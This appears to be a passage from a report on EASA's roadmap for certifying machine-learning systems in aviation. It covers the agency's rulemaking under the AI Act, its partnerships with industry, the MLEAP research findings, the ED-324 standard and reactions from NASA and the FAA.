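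This went beyond the view in the 2020 roadmap. A special condition becomes part of the certification basis, so the applicant has to meet it even though the concept papers are not binding. Using a special condition also implies that the existing specifications needed additions as well as new ways of complying with them. The method suits a handful of early projects, but each new applicant has to settle the terms with EASA, and companies that have not yet applied have little certainty about what will be required.

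EASA also changed its mind about a single policy. While working on the guidance, it found that the fields of aviation shared most of the problems but had some needs of their own. Roadmap 2.0 therefore proposed a mixed approach. EASA would first write general rules called "Part-AI", with requirements for authorities, organisations and the trustworthiness of AI systems. It would then go through each field and add or adapt rules where necessary.

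The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gave EASA a legal reason to proceed. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI on matters such as data, transparency and human oversight. It applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends EASA's governing regulation so that future aviation rules on AI must take those requirements into account. When the Act was still a proposal, EASA expected this to affect rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. A manufacturer would meet the Act's requirements through aviation certification, without a separate procedure.

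EASA is doing this work under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list two objectives, first to respond to the AI Act and second to deploy AI in particular fields of aviation. The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, which contains draft specifications for Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data. EASA intends the specifications to support the fields named in Article 108 and to suit others later. EASA also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

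The NPA resembles the first step planned in 2023 but differs in legal form. EASA can issue detailed specifications itself, whereas the Commission must adopt binding rules such as Part-AI. The specifications alone will not determine which organisations must follow them, or when.

The consultation was originally due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, but ended in March. As of 10 September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The second NPA, which is meant to apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation, had not appeared by then either, although EASA had planned it for 2026.

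This makes the 2026 date for final Level 1 and 2 guidance doubtful. The roadmap's 2020 action plan said final guidance would come mainly through rulemaking, so another concept paper would not be enough. In September EASA had less than four months left to answer the comments and adopt the specifications, and it had not begun consulting on how they would apply to each field.

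## Who was to do the work, and how did industry and other regulators respond?

EASA did not expect to carry out the roadmap alone. Its action plan lists 19 actions, grouped by the people it would work with:

| Partner | What EASA planned to do |
|---|---|
| Its own staff (3 actions) | Raise awareness through seminars and workshops; identify the skills staff need and train them; gain practical experience in industry projects |
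| Industry and other stakeholders (4) | Sign long-term partnerships; study AI developments with companies; evaluate how others oversee AI; promote EU policies and its own best practices |
| EU and national bodies (4) | Liaise with the Commission's AI initiatives; reflect EU guidelines in its own policy; involve the innovation networks of national authorities; join the groups that write industry standards |
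| Research institutes (3) | Map research and set priorities; engage with research organisations; take part in research |
| Deliverables (5) | Publish first guidance for each of the three levels, learn from its use, and write the final guidance |

The plan gives no budget or staff numbers for any of these actions.

EASA sought so much cooperation because its own staff lacked experience with AI. It wrote that, unlike engineers in industry, they were not directly involved in developing AI and risked knowing less about it than the companies they oversee. This could harm EASA's core work of certifying products, writing rules and approving organisations. Training would not be enough, so EASA wanted its staff to work with AI in practice as soon as possible. It also had to adapt its processes and bring in new companies that might lack aviation's safety culture. EASA called partnership with industry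 "the only possible way" to do all this.

### Contracts and memoranda

An Innovation Partnership Contract (IPC) covers a single project at the conceptual stage, before any application for certification. The company receives technical advice and learns what a safety regulator will expect, which is especially useful to a start-up. EASA sees the technology early enough to find gaps in its rules. The two CoDANN studies with Daedalean were IPCs. According to EASA, another IPC, with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, led to an April 2023 report on using formal methods to meet EASA's objectives for machine learning.

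Companies pay for this help by the hour. Under the current terms, set out in EASA's *Innovation Services*, an IPC should establish whether the concept is feasible and produce a first set of draft policies, guidelines and plans for changing the rules. To start, the company sends EASA a request form listing the tasks it wants the agency to complete and the hours it expects each to take. EASA can refuse or delay the work if the idea is too immature or the agency's experts are busy.

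A memorandum of cooperation is broader and does not depend on one project. EASA and a large company agree to exchange information about innovation, and may also run joint training and workshops or exchange staff. By February 2020 EASA had signed such agreements, or was discussing them, with makers of aeroplanes, helicopters, engines and airport equipment, and with maintenance companies. Airbus Helicopters had signed one by October 2019. ASDNews (2019) reported that its purpose was to develop the next generation of vertical take-off aircraft together with the regulatory framework they would need. Ky told Airport Technology that what EASA learned from new technologies played "a significant role" in preparing its certification methods.

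In the presentation *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0*, the agency's AI project manager, Soudain (2020), named Airbus, Thales and Daedalean among EASA's industrial partners. The research partners included the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and DEEL, a French-Canadian project on dependable machine learning. EASA tested its draft guidance on examples from several fields, such as Daedalean's runway detection and a tool EASA was developing to estimate fuel consumption.

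### Writing the method with future applicants

These partnerships raise a question of independence, because a company that helps the regulator decide what evidence is sufficient may later have to supply that evidence. Daedalean is the clearest case. EASA used findings from both CoDANN studies in drafting its Level 1 guidance, according to the agency's page on the report by Cima and colleagues. Daedalean also supplied the technology for PilotEye, which was awaiting approval soon after that guidance appeared. Even a company acting in good faith is likely to propose methods its own technology can satisfy, and a regulator that knows less about the subject may not notice what is missing.

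EASA does not appear to have answered this concern directly. Its closest answer is that it separates advice from certification. After an IPC, a company with a more mature product can sign a Pre-Application Contract, under which EASA drafts material for the product's future certification basis. That contract must state that EASA cannot grant a certificate based on the contract alone. The company still has to apply and demonstrate compliance in the normal way.

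This rule protects the decision on a particular product, but not the method EASA will use to judge it, which the company may already have influenced. Publishing the method protects it better, because competitors, researchers and other authorities can then object. EASA put its draft guidance and draft specifications out for public comment, and it published the CoDANN reports. The second report came out in May 2021, as AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reported, but without an appendix on whether graphics processors running AI could comply with EASA's guidance on airborne electronics. EASA announced the appendix in an update of January 2024.

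### What the research found

EASA planned to map existing research projects, identify the important gaps, and set priorities with researchers. It would then follow the relevant projects and promote or launch any that were missing.

The main result was the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. It ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400 from the EU's Horizon Europe programme, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary that advises on safety and security, led the work. Its partners were LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, and Numalis, a French company that sells software for checking the reliability of AI.

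The W-shaped process told developers what they had to demonstrate, but often not how. MLEAP looked for practical methods of showing that training data is complete and representative, that a model will perform well on new data, and that small disturbances will not upset it. The team first tried methods on small, simple datasets and then applied the promising ones to three aviation tasks, which Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, describe:

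- **Transcribing air traffic control.** A model turns controllers' spoken instructions into text despite noise, fast speech and accents, including French and Chinese. The target was an error in no more than 10% of words.
- **Inspecting aircraft.** A model finds dents and lightning damage in images, with a target accuracy of 95%.
- **Avoiding collisions between drones.** A neural network reproduces the large tables of instructions used by a collision avoidance system called ACAS Xu.

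Data proved difficult to judge. To measure whether a dataset is complete, a developer would need to know the full range of situations that exist, which is usually uncertain. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no tool they tested could isolate even some of them, and experts still had to interpret the results.

Making a data set representative can also conflict with covering rare cases. Suppose one aircraft panel in a thousand has lightning damage. A representative set of 10,000 photographs would contain about ten damaged panels, probably too few for a model to learn from. Adding more photographs of damaged panels would improve coverage but make the set less representative. The team recommended that developers first define the intended operating conditions, use them to decide what data to collect, and use the trained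 model's mistakes to find weaknesses in the data.

The team tested "generalisation bounds", mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on unseen examples than on those used to develop it. One classical form, leaving out constants and logarithms, limits the gap to about √(d ÷ n), where n is the number of training examples and d is a measure of the model's complexity. With 100,000 training examples and d = 1,000, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. If d is 10 million instead, the limit is 1,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

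MLEAP used a range of bounds but found a similar pattern. Its results were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, a serious limitation because camera-based systems such as Daedalean's depend on deep networks. Galibert and colleagues suggested supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of a model's errors. They also warned that a figure such as 95% accuracy means little until developers know how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. For example, a damage detector might miss a few dents of every kind, or it might miss every dent near a door.

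The team compared three kinds of method for assessing robustness. Statistical tests are relatively easy to apply but can only sample the possible inputs. Formal methods can prove that a model behaves correctly, but usually only around a specific input. For example, a proof might show that no small change in brightness alters the model's answer for one photograph, but it would not cover other photographs. Field trials and expert judgement give less confidence, and the team suggested considering them for low-criticality uses. It recommended combining methods.

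The project produced a six-step development procedure and a checklist rather than a complete means of compliance. Galibert and colleagues wrote that the available methods covered classification systems reasonably well, but that transcription and other types of system needed much more scientific work. EASA used the project's first findings in the second issue of its concept paper and expected the final findings to support its rulemaking. The report does not bind the agency, which is appropriate given the companies involved. Airbus supplied some of the models and data, and Numalis sells a tool for the kind of formal analysis that the report partly recommends.

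### The industry standard

Aviation authorities often accept technical standards written by committees of companies and officials, such as DO-178C for software, rather than writing every detail themselves. For machine learning, EASA relied on a joint committee formed in 2019 by EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and SAE International, its American-based counterpart. The committee's two halves are called WG-114 and G-34. EASA was already a member when it published the roadmap.

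The committee began with a report on why existing standards did not fit. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) also set out what a new standard would have to contain. A list of agreed terms followed in December 2024. The standard itself, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has taken longer:

- EUROCAE at one point aimed to publish it by 31 December 2025.
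- By August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. A first ballot had closed that April, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments.
- In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only supervised models that do not learn in service, and developers cannot use it for software above Level C, the level for failures with major effects. This would suit a traffic warning system like PilotEye, but not a system that replaces a pilot. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second edition, and human factors and information security for separate reports. It plans to publish worked examples and supporting information for the standard in June 2027, so the first companies to use the standard may not have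 them.

Large manufacturers have a strong position on the committee too. Its two chairs come from Airbus and Thales, both of which EASA named as partners on AI. They have relevant expertise, and the committee also includes authorities and universities. But many of the same organisations contributed to both the standard and EASA's guidance, so the standard is not a fully independent check on that guidance.

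### First reactions to the roadmap

Early coverage was mostly descriptive. AIN's *EASA's Early Roadmap on AI Warns of Ethical Imperatives* (2020), published three weeks after the roadmap, focused on public trust and the EU ethics guidelines. It reported that society would need "complete trust" in AI's ethical foundations before the industry could use the technology in everyday operations. EASA expected trustworthiness to be essential for public acceptance, but did not demand complete trust.

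Matt Hervey, of the law firm Gowling WLG, paid more attention to the technical problems and called the regulatory challenges "immense". He pointed out that EASA had listed several research projects on explainability, which meant the problem was unsolved. EASA had also admitted a gap in its staff's knowledge of AI. Hervey wrote that companies were short of AI specialists too, and that some would struggle to match the salaries offered by technology and finance firms. The same shortage could make it harder for EASA to close its own gap by hiring.

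Hervey thought that aviation's precise rules might become a model for other products that can injure people, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. His summary of the timetable gives 2022 to 2025 as the period for certifying Level 1 systems, but EASA assigned those years to a general phase of crew assistance and put the first approvals in 2025.

### Responses to the later guidance

More detailed technical criticism came after EASA had published draft guidance that engineers could try to apply. In May 2021, Guillaume Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* compared each objective in the draft Level 1 guidance with the tools his colleagues at NASA had developed. NASA does aviation research but does not regulate airlines or aircraft.

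His main criticism concerned the objective that applicants provide measurable guarantees of generalisation. The methods EASA suggested assumed that training data, test data and data in service all come from the same statistical distribution. Brat thought this would probably hold for predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend, because developers have a lot of similar flight data. It was not safe to assume for a camera used to detect runways or debris, since the images it captures in service will probably differ from those used in training, and a test based on the assumption would then produce far too much confidence.

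NASA's alternative was to build a series of test sets, each less like the training data than the one before, and measure how quickly performance fell. For a runway camera, developers might move from the original airport to a similar one, and then to one with different markings and weather. The results would show how much change the network could handle. Part of the framework still holds despite Brat's criticism, because the draft also called for monitors that warn people when inputs leave the conditions for which developers have established the model's performance. Developers would need to decide where those conditions end, and NASA's tests offer a way to do so.

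Brat also found gaps in the available tools. NASA's program for checking requirements handled only true-or-false statements and would need to be extended to handle requirements expressed as probabilities. More basically, he saw a need to define what an ML failure is and how to represent it in a safety analysis. Conventional analysis traces the effects of a broken part through the aircraft, but a network can give a wrong answer even when nothing in it has broken.

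EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, acted more as a partner than as an outside reviewer. Soudain listed it as the source of an example about predicting aircraft trajectories, and EASA took part in the aviation sector's FLY AI group.

The FAA studied the W-shaped process with Daedalean. In a joint 2022 report, they applied it to a camera-based system that guides small aircraft towards a runway, and the work included flight tests in Florida. The study gave the FAA direct experience of the method, but it was not an independent test, because Daedalean had helped to design the process and was applying it to its own technology.

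In 2024 the FAA published its own *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Like EASA, the FAA wanted to introduce AI gradually, gain experience where the risk is lower, and use industry standards. It also distinguished models that are fixed after training from those that continue to learn. The two authorities differ more in how they describe AI. The FAA warned against personifying it and wanted it treated as a tool, with people responsible for the result. EASA had defined AI by its resemblance to human performance, had mentioned giving it a "licence", and later wrote of "human-AI teaming". The FAA's principles focus on safety and have no equivalent of EASA's opening questions about fairness and societal well-being. A company seeking approval from both may therefore have to prepare evidence on ethics for EASA that the FAA does not request.

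Researchers have begun to use EASA's concepts in their own designs. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites the second concept paper and the draft ED-324 standard. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at DLR based their framework on learning assurance. DLR was already one of EASA's research partners, so its use of the concept is weaker evidence of wider acceptance than adoption by an unconnected group would be.

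Companies have also shown interest. Ryan reported that EASA received 50 entries for its first "AI Olympics" in September 2026 and chose ten finalists. One, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information and compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot. Another, Xcert AI, helps engineers work through certification requirements.
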